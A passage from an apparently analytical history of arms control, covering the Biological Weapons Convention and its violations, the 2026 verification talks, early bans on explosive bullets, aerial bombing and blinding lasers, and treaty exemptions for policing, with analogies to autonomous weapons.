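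Nixon's order did not mention toxins, the poisons that living things make. Botulinum toxin comes from a bacterium, but it is a lifeless chemical that cannot multiply or spread from person to person. The army could therefore have gone on growing bacteria at Pine Bluff, extracted the poison and called it a chemical weapon, which Nixon had allowed it to keep. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, *The New York Times* soon reported that government agencies disagreed about how to classify toxins. Mauroni notes that even Kissinger needed a navy captain to explain to him what a toxin was.

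The stock of toxins was fairly small. A December memorandum to Kissinger, which Wampler summarises, listed 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin and a few hundred pounds of staphylococcal enterotoxin, a bacterial poison that causes severe food poisoning. There were also research samples of shellfish poison and snake venom. The Joint Chiefs thought only the enterotoxin was worth further work.

One possible compromise was to give up toxins from bacteria but keep the right to make the same substances by chemical synthesis, which would have left the armed forces with the same weapons. In February 1970 Nixon instead renounced all toxins, however they were made. The 1972 Convention closed the same gap by covering toxins "whatever their origin or method of production". A rule on armed robots could leave a similar gap if it covered autonomous machines but exempted identical ones with a nominal human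 operator.

### Weapons that had worked in trials

By 1969 there was good evidence that biological weapons could do enormous harm. In early 1965, American jets sprayed infectious bacteria near Johnston Atoll in the Pacific, upwind of small vessels carrying caged monkeys. In 1968 the armed forces tested staphylococcal enterotoxin near Eniwetok Atoll. They calculated that a single weapon could cover about 2,400 square kilometres, one and a half times the area of Greater London, and make about 30% of the unprotected people there ill.

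Jonathan Tucker, a biological weapons specialist, wrote in *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, that Nixon ended the US programme just as it had succeeded after 25 years of work. Tucker and Mahan (2009) also write in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that both superpowers had advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The staff who found no clear military use for the weapons also warned, in the same summary, that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles.

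Those findings are compatible, because a weapon's usefulness depends on who holds it. The United States could already destroy any city with nuclear weapons, so it gained little from a slower and less predictable way of killing people. A poorer country could gain a great deal from biological weapons. The staff thought that almost any industrial nation could make biological agents, and that a secret attack could kill a large part of the American population before anyone identified the attacker.

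Meselson argued that it was therefore against American interests to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction and show other countries how to make it. On this view, renunciation was also meant to discourage other countries from developing such weapons. That motive was real but is easy to exaggerate, since the staff summary gave much more space to the weapons' doubtful value and the political damage of keeping them.

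### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed in 1968 that biological weapons be dealt with separately from chemical ones. Several armies still kept gas as a deterrent, so a ban on chemical weapons would need inspection and might take many years to negotiate, while biological weapons had fewer defenders. The Soviet Union objected that a separate treaty would make chemical weapons look more acceptable, but it relented in March 1971. That August the Soviet Union and the United States submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972.

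In Article I, governments promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans equipment designed to deliver them "for hostile purposes or in armed conflict". Because governments may not possess the weapons at all, the ban has no exception for using them on their own people.

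This definition depends on the purpose for which a microbe is held. A hospital laboratory may keep a vial of anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to give a peaceful reason for holding a tonne of dried spores. The drafters did not have to list every dangerous microbe, so the treaty also covers organisms that nobody had discovered or created in 1972. But anyone checking compliance has to work out what a laboratory is for. Barnard and colleagues had rejected an inspected ban on atomic bombs for much the same reason. Their remedy, an international monopoly on the dangerous work, would have been unworkable for biology because drug companies, breweries and vaccine makers all grow microbes in similar tanks.

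Article II gave governments nine months from the treaty's entry into force, in March 1975, to destroy their stocks or turn them to peaceful uses. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, and all parties promise to cooperate with any investigation the council starts. But a permanent member can veto an investigation of itself. The British draft had been somewhat stronger, with a separate procedure for the UN secretary-general to investigate reports of the weapons' use.

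American officials saw before they signed that the lack of inspection was a weakness. Kissinger's paper for the November 1969 meeting said that nobody wanted to accept the British draft as it stood, and that some officials feared it would undermine American demands for verification in other talks. The United States could still accept a treaty without inspectors because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons, so the treaty required little more of it, and because any country that cheated would still face American nuclear weapons.

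### Who broke the ban

The Soviet Union signed the Convention on the first day. The next year its leaders ordered a large expansion of their biological weapons programme, and in 1974 they created Biopreparat, an agency that officially made vaccines and medicines. By common estimates, the whole programme employed around 60,000 people at its height, about half of them in Biopreparat. Ken Alibek, the agency's former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992. He said that one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production. The American stock awaiting destruction after Nixon's decision included a little over 200 pounds of anthrax, about one three-thousandth of that amount.

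Wampler suggests that American behaviour helped motivate the Soviet programme. Soviet officials knew that American defensive research could include offensive questions. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the CIA had kept a small store of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in defiance of Nixon's order. Suspicion may well have helped keep the Soviet programme going, but the CIA revelations cannot explain a decision Soviet leaders had made two years earlier.

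In April 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory and pressed Moscow for an explanation, but they could not send anyone to look. Meselson, who advised the CIA on the case, found the meat story plausible for years.

He finally took a team to the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, but two local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes, which showed that victims had inhaled the spores. The team interviewed families and read gravestones, and published its results in *Science* in 1994. It identified 77 patients, at least 66 of whom had died, and mapped where the patients had been during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from the laboratory. Sheep and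 cattle had died further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. Infected meat would not have produced that pattern. The team estimated that the escaped spores might have weighed less than a gram.

Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed the scale of the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered an end to offensive work. Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years and never included the main military laboratories.

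Iraq signed the Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. In the meantime, it had made about 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax. It had loaded biological agents into more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads but did not use them. After the war, UN inspectors had far wider powers than any arms treaty had provided, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit production. Their best clue was that Iraq had imported some 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted loading the weapons only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August 1995. Inspectors can find a biological programme, but they may need years, access to trade records and some luck.

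| Government | Status under the Convention | What it made or kept | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Party from 1975 | A small CIA store of germs and toxins | Senate inquiry, 1975 |
| Soviet Union | Party from 1975 | A programme employing about 60,000 people | Defectors, from 1989 |
| South Africa | Party from 1975 | Bacteria and poisons for killing opponents of apartheid | Prosecutors and the truth commission, 1997–98 |
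| Iraq | Signed 1972, party from 1991 | Bombs and warheads filled with agents | Post-war UN inspectors and a defector, 1995 |

The Convention's procedures uncovered none of these programmes. The United States never took Sverdlovsk to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 2022 Russia became the first government to use the complaint procedure, when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

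### Why the inspection protocol failed

After the Cold War the parties tried to add inspection to the Convention. From 1995 to 2001 they negotiated a supplementary treaty, called a protocol, and their chairman's draft ran to about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain production plants. A new organisation would have sent inspectors to a random selection of these sites, and any party could have asked it to investigate a suspicious place or outbreak.

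The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. According to Wampler, the Bush administration did so because it doubted that the protocol could verify compliance and feared that it would put US biological defence work and companies' confidential information at risk.

The doubt about verification was reasonable, because a government could clean a tank before inspectors arrived or do its illegal work at an undeclared site, and a report of no violations would then be misleading. Supporters replied that random visits would at least make a large programme harder to hide behind a legitimate business. That is a fair answer for a programme the size of Biopreparat, but a much weaker one for a small laboratory.

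Worries about secrecy reflected the same trade-off between transparency and security that had helped to defeat the atomic plan, with drug companies' trade secrets now at stake as well as military ones. The worries also had a less flattering side, because some American projects would have been awkward to explain to an inspector. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly copied a Soviet germ bomblet and built a small production plant from parts anyone could buy. Officials said the projects were defensive, and they may have been. Weeks later, anthrax sent through the post killed five Americans. The FBI eventually concluded that the attacker was a scientist at the army's defence laboratory at Fort Detrick.

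Export controls on biological equipment were another obstacle. Several developing countries, including Iran, wanted the protocol to loosen them, and Western governments refused. The talks ended once the United States rejected the whole approach, but the negotiators might have failed to agree on a final text even if the Americans had stayed.

### The talks in December 2026

Governments did not seriously reopen the question of verification until 2022, when they created a working group on strengthening the Convention. The group covers seven subjects, including verification, scientific advice and help for poorer countries. It works by consensus, so any one delegation can block a decision. In December 2025 it failed to adopt its final report, as Guthrie reported, and had to continue for another year.

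Richard Guthrie, who has covered the Convention's meetings since 2006, reported daily on the August session in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). On the first morning, several delegations refused to confirm wording they had already accepted in informal talks. The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, told them, "We are paid to find language that can be accepted for everybody." By the end of the session, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text, but the rest contains some of the oldest disputes, and everything remains provisional until they accept the whole report.

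The United States questioned calling any verification arrangements "legally-binding". Russia and Iran had objected to the general direction of the report at earlier sessions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singles out export controls as particularly difficult. Some governments want easier access to biological materials and equipment for peaceful uses, while others insist on their right to refuse sales that could help someone make weapons. The same disagreement had troubled the protocol talks 25 years earlier.

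The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five working days to finish. In a video message, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, warned delegates that the Convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Agreement that week would not immediately provide one, because the draft would leave verification to a further working group. The draft would also set up one body to advise on science and another to organise cooperation. A conference of all the parties would consider the report in 2027.

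Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of talks.

### Did the ban hold because nobody needed the weapon?

Chemical weapons provide the best evidence that biological weapons were banned because of their low military utility. Nixon reviewed the two kinds of weapon together, and he renounced biological weapons but kept chemical ones because his generals thought them useful. In 1969 the United States had about 30,000 tons of lethal chemical agents. Governments did not agree to ban chemical weapons until 1993, and they gave that treaty the inspectors that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. People found poison gas repugnant too, so moral revulsion does not explain the difference nearly as well as the military's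 expectations do.

But this explains American policy better than the behaviour of other countries. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, yet it had tens of thousands of people working on biological weapons, which Washington considered redundant. Countries without nuclear weapons had even more reason to want a cheap substitute. If usefulness were the whole explanation, we would expect more of them to have built biological arsenals as the science improved.

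The other explanation is that the Convention created a norm, a shared expectation that affects what governments do even when nobody can punish them. Governments that broke the ban hid their programs and lied when challenged, while nuclear powers display their missiles at parades. Almost 190 governments have joined the Convention, and none anywhere now admits to having biological weapons. No country has openly gone back to them, even though they have become potentially more useful since biologists learned to transfer genes between organisms in 1973. CBW Events gives the Convention a major share of the credit for the weapons' limited spread. Guterres likewise said that it had helped prevent "this horror" for more than 50 years, in remarks quoted by Hürriyet Daily News in *AI boosting biological weapons threat*.

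Such claims are hard to test because a successful secret programme leaves the same public record as compliance. Western governments did not grasp the size of the Soviet effort until it had been running for more than fifteen years. In recent years the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes, which both deny. The absence of large-scale germ warfare, which nuclear deterrence or fear of epidemics may partly explain, is much better established than the absence of germ weapons.

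Both explanations seem partly right, at different times. The weapons' low utility made it easy for the United States to give them up and accept a treaty without inspectors. The norm then made being caught more damaging, which probably deterred some governments and drove others into secrecy. Secrecy makes a weapon less useful, since a government can hardly threaten anyone with germs it denies having, or train a whole army to use them. But the need for secrecy did not stop the Soviet Union from preparing to use them in a major war.

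The norm may face a harder test if biological weapons become easier to control. In August 2026 Meyer told delegates that researchers had used artificial intelligence to design viruses not previously seen in nature. Nixon's advisers objected that the weapons were slow, unreliable and liable to infect the attacker's own side. If scientists overcame those problems and governments still kept no biological weapons, the case that the norm restrains governments would be much stronger than it is now.

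## Weapons restricted before wide use: bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers

Governments banned biological weapons only after several of them had built and tested arsenals. They restricted explosive bullets in 1868, bombing from balloons in 1899 and blinding lasers in 1995 at a much earlier stage of each weapon's development, so these are the closest cases to restraint before deployment. Armies have largely respected the rules on bullets and lasers, but the ban on bombing lapsed after five years, and bombing from aircraft later destroyed whole cities.

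### Explosive and expanding bullets

In 1863 the Russian army developed a bullet to blow up ammunition wagons, which exploded when it hit something hard. An 1867 version also exploded on hitting something soft, so it would have burst inside a soldier's body. Russia offered to give the bullet up if other countries did the same, and invited them to a conference in St Petersburg in 1868. It may have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting the weapon, and it had suffered some 256,000 casualties in the Crimean War, which ended in 1856.

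The delegates banned explosive or inflammable projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The limit separated bullets from artillery shells, which armies wanted to keep. According to the declaration's preamble, quoted in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling soldiers is enough to achieve it. A weapon goes beyond that aim if it adds to the suffering of men who are already disabled or makes their death inevitable. An ordinary bullet could already disable a soldier, so making it explode inside him added little military advantage.

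Britain relied on better technology to make up for its small army, and disliked any limit on new inventions. It secured a clause confining the ban to wars between signatories, which left Britain free to use such bullets in its colonies. Nineteen states joined, nearly all European.

Armies now routinely break the letter of the declaration by using tracer rounds, small grenades and explosive bullets for use against equipment that weigh less than 400 grams. But *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that armies have kept to the declaration's spirit, because they do not commonly use bullets intended to explode inside a person.

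Governments later extended the ban to a weapon its drafters had not foreseen. In the 1890s the British found that their new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once. The arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a bullet that spread on impact, without exploding, and did far more damage. In 1898 Members of Parliament asked whether it broke the St Petersburg declaration. The government replied, correctly, that the bullet was not explosive, but it had more trouble answering the charge that it was ignoring the declaration's spirit. At The Hague the next year, the president of the commission studying the matter pointed out that the proposed ban resembled language Britain had already approved. The conference banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body.

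Other European powers were glad to ban a bullet that mainly Britain used. Britain refused to join the ban until 1907, when it agreed in order to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet. The United States never joined and uses expanding bullets for a few tasks such as hostage rescue, but armies generally avoid them. The ban extended an early rule to cover a new invention. It was not early restraint in the strict sense, because British troops already had dum-dums.

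### Bombing from balloons and aeroplanes

The delegates of 1899 also banned dropping explosives from balloons, a practice that hardly existed. These bombs would hurt their victims no more than shells from a gun, but the delegates worried about whom the bombs would hit. A balloon could drift over the front line and bomb an undefended town, and its crew could barely aim. The delegates limited the ban to five years because they expected steerable balloons to become more accurate. France, Germany, Italy and Russia were among the countries that ratified it. Britain refused, and Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, urged the forces to explore bombing from balloons.

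By the next Hague conference, in 1907, the two sides had swapped positions on the ban. The Wright brothers had flown an aeroplane in 1903. France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed renewing the ban, while Britain supported it because aircraft might threaten its naval supremacy. The conference renewed the ban, as Scharre and Lamberth record, but several leading powers did not ratify it. The lawyer Arthur Kuhn wrote in 1910 that governments had accepted the original ban largely because nobody had made much progress in attacking from the air.

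The 1907 conference did adopt a lasting rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", a phrase meant to cover aircraft. In November 1911 an Italian pilot dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, in Libya. Early in the First World War a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians. By the end of the war, air raids had killed about 1,400 people in Britain.

In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted a full set of rules for air warfare. The rules banned bombing intended to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. If airmen could not hit a target without bombing civilians indiscriminately, they could not attack it. But near the front they could bomb a town if the troops there seemed important enough to justify the danger to its people. Factories, ports and railway stations stood in or near cities, and bombing was very inaccurate, so an air force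 that obeyed the rules strictly could have attacked very little. The governments concerned never adopted the rules. In the early 1930s the United States proposed abolishing bombers altogether, but some governments feared that a country could convert its airliners into bombers.

When war began in September 1939, Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the 1907 rule protected only undefended towns. It was more careful with Britain, which could hit back. That restraint ended after German crews lost their way on 24 August 1940 and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany launched the Blitz. The Royal Air Force estimated that by the end of the war, bombing had destroyed at least 40 percent of each of more than twenty German cities. Governments did not agree on detailed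 rules for bombing targets on land until 1977, which was 78 years after the balloon ban.

### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, and some lasers can damage the retina in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they gather more light. Many military rangefinders use wavelengths that reach the retina, so they can also blind people.

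Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). If we date credible foresight from that proposal rather than from 1986, the gap before the ban grows from nine years to 22. Government experts discussed such weapons at conferences in 1974 and 1976, but some thought they were unlikely to appear soon. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalled in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the "science fiction" objection of 1986 came mostly from governments that had not followed the research.

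This objection was awkward to answer because most of the governments that raised it saw no reason to spend time on a threat that might never appear, and were not defending the weapons themselves. Between 1989 and 1991 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), where Doswald-Beck was a lawyer, gathered laser specialists, eye doctors, psychiatrists and military experts to examine the evidence. They heard that about half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but that blinded soldiers never do. Even an advanced hospital probably could not save their sight.

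American delegates argued that it was better to blind people than to kill them. Peters, who attended the later negotiations for Human Rights Watch, replies that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they injure. Soldiers who were not blinded would therefore usually suffer wounds that might heal. An army could also blind soldiers and then shoot them, so using the laser would not save their lives.

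Campaigners against blinding lasers had almost no victims to show, so they used the victims of gas. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet linking lasers to the gas attacks of 1918, and its campaign displayed photographs of soldiers blinded by gas, according to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*. The comparison showed people what the injury looked like and associated lasers with a weapon that governments had already condemned.

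Blinding lasers became much harder to dismiss in 1995, when Norinco, a Chinese arms company, exhibited the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser, and advertised its ability to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. That year the United States was about to produce the Laser Countermeasure System, a portable weapon that could burn out retinas from up to 3,000 feet away. The ICRC warned that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. Countries with advanced armies could therefore expect only a brief advantage before their own soldiers were at risk.

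The ICRC's 2019 article *Autonomous Weapons Systems* calls this stage the "viability window", when a usable weapon is close enough to alarm governments but no army has yet taken it into battle, and recommends seeking a ban then. Lasers support this advice, as do explosive bullets, which governments banned a year after Russia improved them. But governments accepted a ban on bombing from the air when it seemed remote, then rejected one once it looked practical. An imminent weapon gets governments' attention, but those that expect to be good at using it may become keener to keep it.

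### The American reversal and the Vienna bargain

U.S. Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier was lawful, because many ordinary wounds also last beyond the war. In January 1995 the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said that a ban on blinding lasers would do more harm to legitimate uses of lasers than good for humanity. President Clinton wrote in February that negotiations on lasers would distract from the more urgent problem of land mines.

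Pressure to change course came from both outside and inside the Pentagon. In May Human Rights Watch exposed ten American laser weapon programmes. In July, 51 members of Congress asked William Perry, the secretary of defense, to prohibit deliberate blinding. On 31 August the military awarded a production contract for the Laser Countermeasure System, and the next day Perry's department announced a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. The department cancelled the system on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the treaty text. By some estimates the United States had spent more than $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding one.

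The United States then worked to keep the ban narrow. The ICRC wanted a simple prohibition on blinding as a method of warfare, and France and Germany supported it. The Americans and British feared that their soldiers might face war crimes charges for blinding someone by accident. Germany replied that soldiers were more likely to be victims of lasers than to be prosecuted, but the narrower version prevailed.

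On 13 October 1995 delegates adopted the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, an addition to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons. It bans the use and transfer, but not the production, of lasers "specifically designed" to blind the naked eye permanently, even if the weapon has other functions. It also does not cover blinding that is incidental to a lawful use, such as attacking optical equipment. This could leave a soldier using binoculars unprotected, because a beam aimed at the lenses also reaches his eyes. Peters argues that such an injury cannot be incidental, since the beam harms the eye before it damages the lenses.

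The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. In a statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield. Prototypes existed, and some armed forces reportedly had such weapons by 1995, so Human Rights Watch slightly overstated the case when it wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, also reported that a flash from an Iraqi bunker had blinded an American soldier in 1991, and that the ICRC considered him one of the first known victims. An ordinary rangefinder might have caused the injury, so the incident does not prove that Iraq had a weapon designed to blind.

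### Can a failed rule still be useful?

Later drafters can build on an early rule even if governments soon break it, as happened with poison gas. Diplomats seldom write law from scratch, so they look for a similar weapon that earlier treaties already cover. On this argument, we should judge an early rule first by what it achieved at the time and later by what others built on it.

Bullets fit the argument well. The principle of 1868 helped campaigners ban expanding bullets in 1899. Governments applied it in 1980 to weapons whose fragments do not show up on X-rays, and the 1995 campaign against blinding lasers also relied on it.

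The early rules on bombing from the air failed, but they still had some influence. France justified its 1915 air raid on German factories by saying that they made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the unratified 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1963, a Tokyo court treated the same rules as customary law when it considered the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The historian Tami Davis Biddle describes the early rules as a "moral trellis" that the fighting never entirely destroyed.

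But this mostly shows that people quoted the rules, which did not save the cities. The 1907 wording even gave Germany an excuse for bombing Warsaw. The devastation of the Second World War was itself a strong reason to write better law, so governments might have reached the 1977 rules without the attempts of 1899 and 1923.

Land mines are a useful comparison because armies used them for decades before a 1980 treaty specifically limited them. That treaty worked badly, yet 122 countries signed a complete ban only seventeen years later, so restrictions that start late can still progress quickly. The early rules on bombing probably made later rules easier to draft, with little downside, but the case that they protected people sooner is much weaker.

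### What makes a ban succeed?

Scharre and Lamberth summarise two earlier lists of conditions for success, by the legal scholars Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. Watts has six criteria:

- how effective the weapon is
- whether it is new
- how widely armies have deployed it
- whether ordinary military medicine can treat the wounds
- how far it disrupts the social or military order
- how notorious it is.

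Crootof focuses on bans and lists eight factors that affect whether they work. A ban is more likely to work if the weapon causes needless suffering or cannot distinguish between soldiers and civilians. It is less likely to work if the weapon has proved useful or does something no other weapon can. Crootof also considers whether the ban is narrow and clear, whether earlier law covers the weapon, what the public and campaigners think, and how many countries join and which ones.

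Scharre and Lamberth reorganise these ideas into two questions. The first is whether governments want the ban, given the weapon's military value and perceived horror. The second is whether a ban could work, which depends on how clear the line is between what is banned and what is allowed, whether countries can obey it in practice, whether they can check on each other, and how many of them must agree. The table applies the main criteria from all three lists.

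| Criterion | Who uses it | Explosive bullets | Bombing from the air | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military usefulness | All three | Some | Little in 1899, great by the 1930s | Disputed, probably modest |
| Especially cruel wounds | All three | Yes | No worse than artillery | Yes |
| Danger to civilians | Crootof; Scharre and Lamberth | Limited | Very high | Some |
| Already widely deployed | Watts | No | Not in 1899; yes by 1923 | No |
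| Clear rule | Crootof; Scharre and Lamberth | Yes, a weight limit | Yes in 1899; no in 1923 | Fairly, but it depends on the designer's purpose |
| Possible to obey in battle | Scharre and Lamberth | Yes | Yes in 1899; barely under the 1923 rules | Yes |
| Earlier law to build on | Crootof; Scharre and Lamberth | Little | Some | A great deal |
| Public pressure | Watts; Crootof | Little | Strong between the wars | Strong |
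| Result | | Obeyed in spirit | Ban lapsed; mass bombing followed | Largely obeyed |

Danger to civilians was not enough to secure a ban, since bombing from the air endangered them most and was restrained least successfully. Public pressure does not explain the different results either, because governments banned explosive bullets without much of a campaign and failed to stop bombing despite widespread horror at it. Watts's novelty criterion is little help in predicting outcomes, since he finds that new weapons have a mixed record.

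Scharre and Lamberth put great weight on clear rules. In the Second World War all the major powers had poison gas, but they hardly used it on the battlefield, even while they were bombing one another's cities. Everyone could recognise the line "no gas", but a rule that allowed bombing factories and not the houses beside them was much harder to follow. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban on military aircraft might therefore have worked better than limits on their use. Clear wording helps governments keep an agreement they still want, but the 1899 ban was about as clear as a rule could be, and the leading air powers gave it up when aircraft became useful.

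The table is also a weak test of the criteria. They came from studying the history of weapons bans, including these cases, so a good fit is unsurprising. A better test would be to score a new weapon against them before anyone knew the result.

### Do governments ban only what they do not want?

All three results have a simpler explanation. Governments might ban the weapons they do not want, obey the bans because they lose nothing by doing so, and refuse to limit anything valuable. In 1928 the legal scholar Morton Royse argued that the more effective a weapon was, the less likely the law was to restrict it. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons fits this pattern.

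The laser ban seems to fit it too. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and its operator may not know whether he has hit anyone. In Somalia in 1995 an American general, Anthony Zinni, forbade his troops to use experimental lasers even to dazzle people. The Vienna conference was also meant to tighten the rules on land mines, which armies used heavily, but it completed only the laser protocol, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute.

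Yet Lodal's statement was incomplete. According to Arkin, the army, the Marine Corps and the special forces had drawn up requirements for small laser weapons by 1992. Earlier military studies had called such lasers "highly effective force multipliers". The requirements covered attacks on enemy sensors as well as eyes, so they do not prove that commanders wanted to blind people. But the Pentagon spent the summer of 1995 arguing about lasers and signed a production contract the day before it changed its policy. The weapon's value was still in dispute, and the campaign probably helped the sceptics win.

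Countries can also support a ban because they fear a weapon will be useful to others. Britain wanted to prohibit bombing from the air in 1907 because aircraft might weaken its navy, and its rivals opposed dum-dum bullets partly because Britain found them useful. These governments would have had less reason to negotiate if everyone had agreed that the weapons were worthless.

Governments can also restrict some uses of a technology and allow others. The 400-gram limit did not cover artillery, and the laser protocol still allows rangefinders, lasers that dazzle temporarily and attacks on electronic sensors. Armies gave up a particularly shocking use and kept most of the military benefit. The laser protocol may save many people's sight, but its success is little evidence that the same armies would give up lasers altogether.

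The dum-dum bullet is the best evidence against the objection, because Britain already had it and publicly defended it before giving it up. Many police forces still choose expanding bullets because they stop people more reliably, which suggests that armies gave up something useful. But Britain's European rivals accepted the same limit, and ordinary bullets were an adequate substitute, while nothing could adequately replace aircraft.

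## Exemptions for policing and colonial rule

*The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets* (Coupland and Loye, 2003) finds that the ban on these bullets has become customary law, which binds even countries that never joined the declaration. But many police forces use them without breaking any treaty, because the ban applies only in war.

Governments have often given up a weapon in wars with one another but kept it for use on the people they rule. A law-enforcement exemption is a clause or limit of scope that lets them do this. An express exemption states that police use is permitted. For example, the League of Nations' *Draft Convention Submitted by the United Kingdom Delegation* (1933) would have abolished bombing from the air "except for police purposes in certain outlying regions". A limit of scope confines the whole agreement to war, so it need not mention the police.

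Other treaties don't mention policing. Such a treaty leaves police free to use a weapon if it only regulates how armies fight, but not if it bans possession, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

### What the treaties leave out

The International Military Commission's 1868 *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* banned explosive bullets only in wars between signatories, and the ban lapsed if a non-signatory joined the war. It also covered only "military or naval troops", so it left out the police even in wartime.

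The International Peace Conference's *Declaration on the Use of Bullets Which Expand or Flatten Easily* of 1899 also applied only to wars between its parties. Sir John Ardagh, a British delegate, argued that Britain needed expanding bullets for colonial wars. He said that a wounded European soldier would stop fighting and wait for help, but that a wounded "savage" would keep charging. The declaration would not have applied to most colonial wars anyway, so this was a poor reason to reject it. British diplomatic papers suggest that the government secretly wanted to keep the bullet for a war in Europe. If so, it thought that shooting colonial subjects with expanding bullets was a more acceptable reason to give.

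The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, to which governments later added the blinding-laser protocol, originally applied mainly to wars between countries. In 2001 governments extended it to civil wars but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots". An army that used a laser to blind enemy soldiers would break the protocol, but a riot squad that used the same laser on demonstrators probably would not, though it might break other laws. A government facing an uprising therefore has a reason to keep calling it a riot. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons under the same convention.

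The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 goes further. Governments promise never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", which rules out nerve gas against their own citizens as well as foreign armies. But the convention permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes", so police may fire tear gas at a crowd although soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare. A sensible reason for this difference is that soldiers who see an unknown gas coming may assume it is nerve gas and retaliate with their own, which demonstrators cannot do.

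The Chemical Weapons Convention does not specify exactly which chemicals police may use. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen held more than 800 hostages, and the gas killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russian officials said the convention did not prohibit the gas. In 2021, nineteen years later, the parties voted over Russia's opposition that spraying drugs of this kind was not a legitimate form of law enforcement.

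| Agreement | How it treats policing | Could a government use the weapon at home? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive bullets, 1868 | Limit of scope: wars between the parties | Yes |
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Limit of scope: wars between the parties | Yes |
| British draft on bombing, 1933 (never adopted) | Express exemption | Yes, in "outlying regions" |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Silence, but possession is banned | No |
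| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Express exemption | Tear gas yes, nerve gas no |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Limit of scope: excludes riots | Probably, unless the fighting amounts to civil war |

### Air control in Iraq

Britain insisted on its 1933 exception because it had been using aircraft to police its empire for more than a decade. The largest experiment was in Iraq, where Britain tried to replace most of its soldiers with aircraft.

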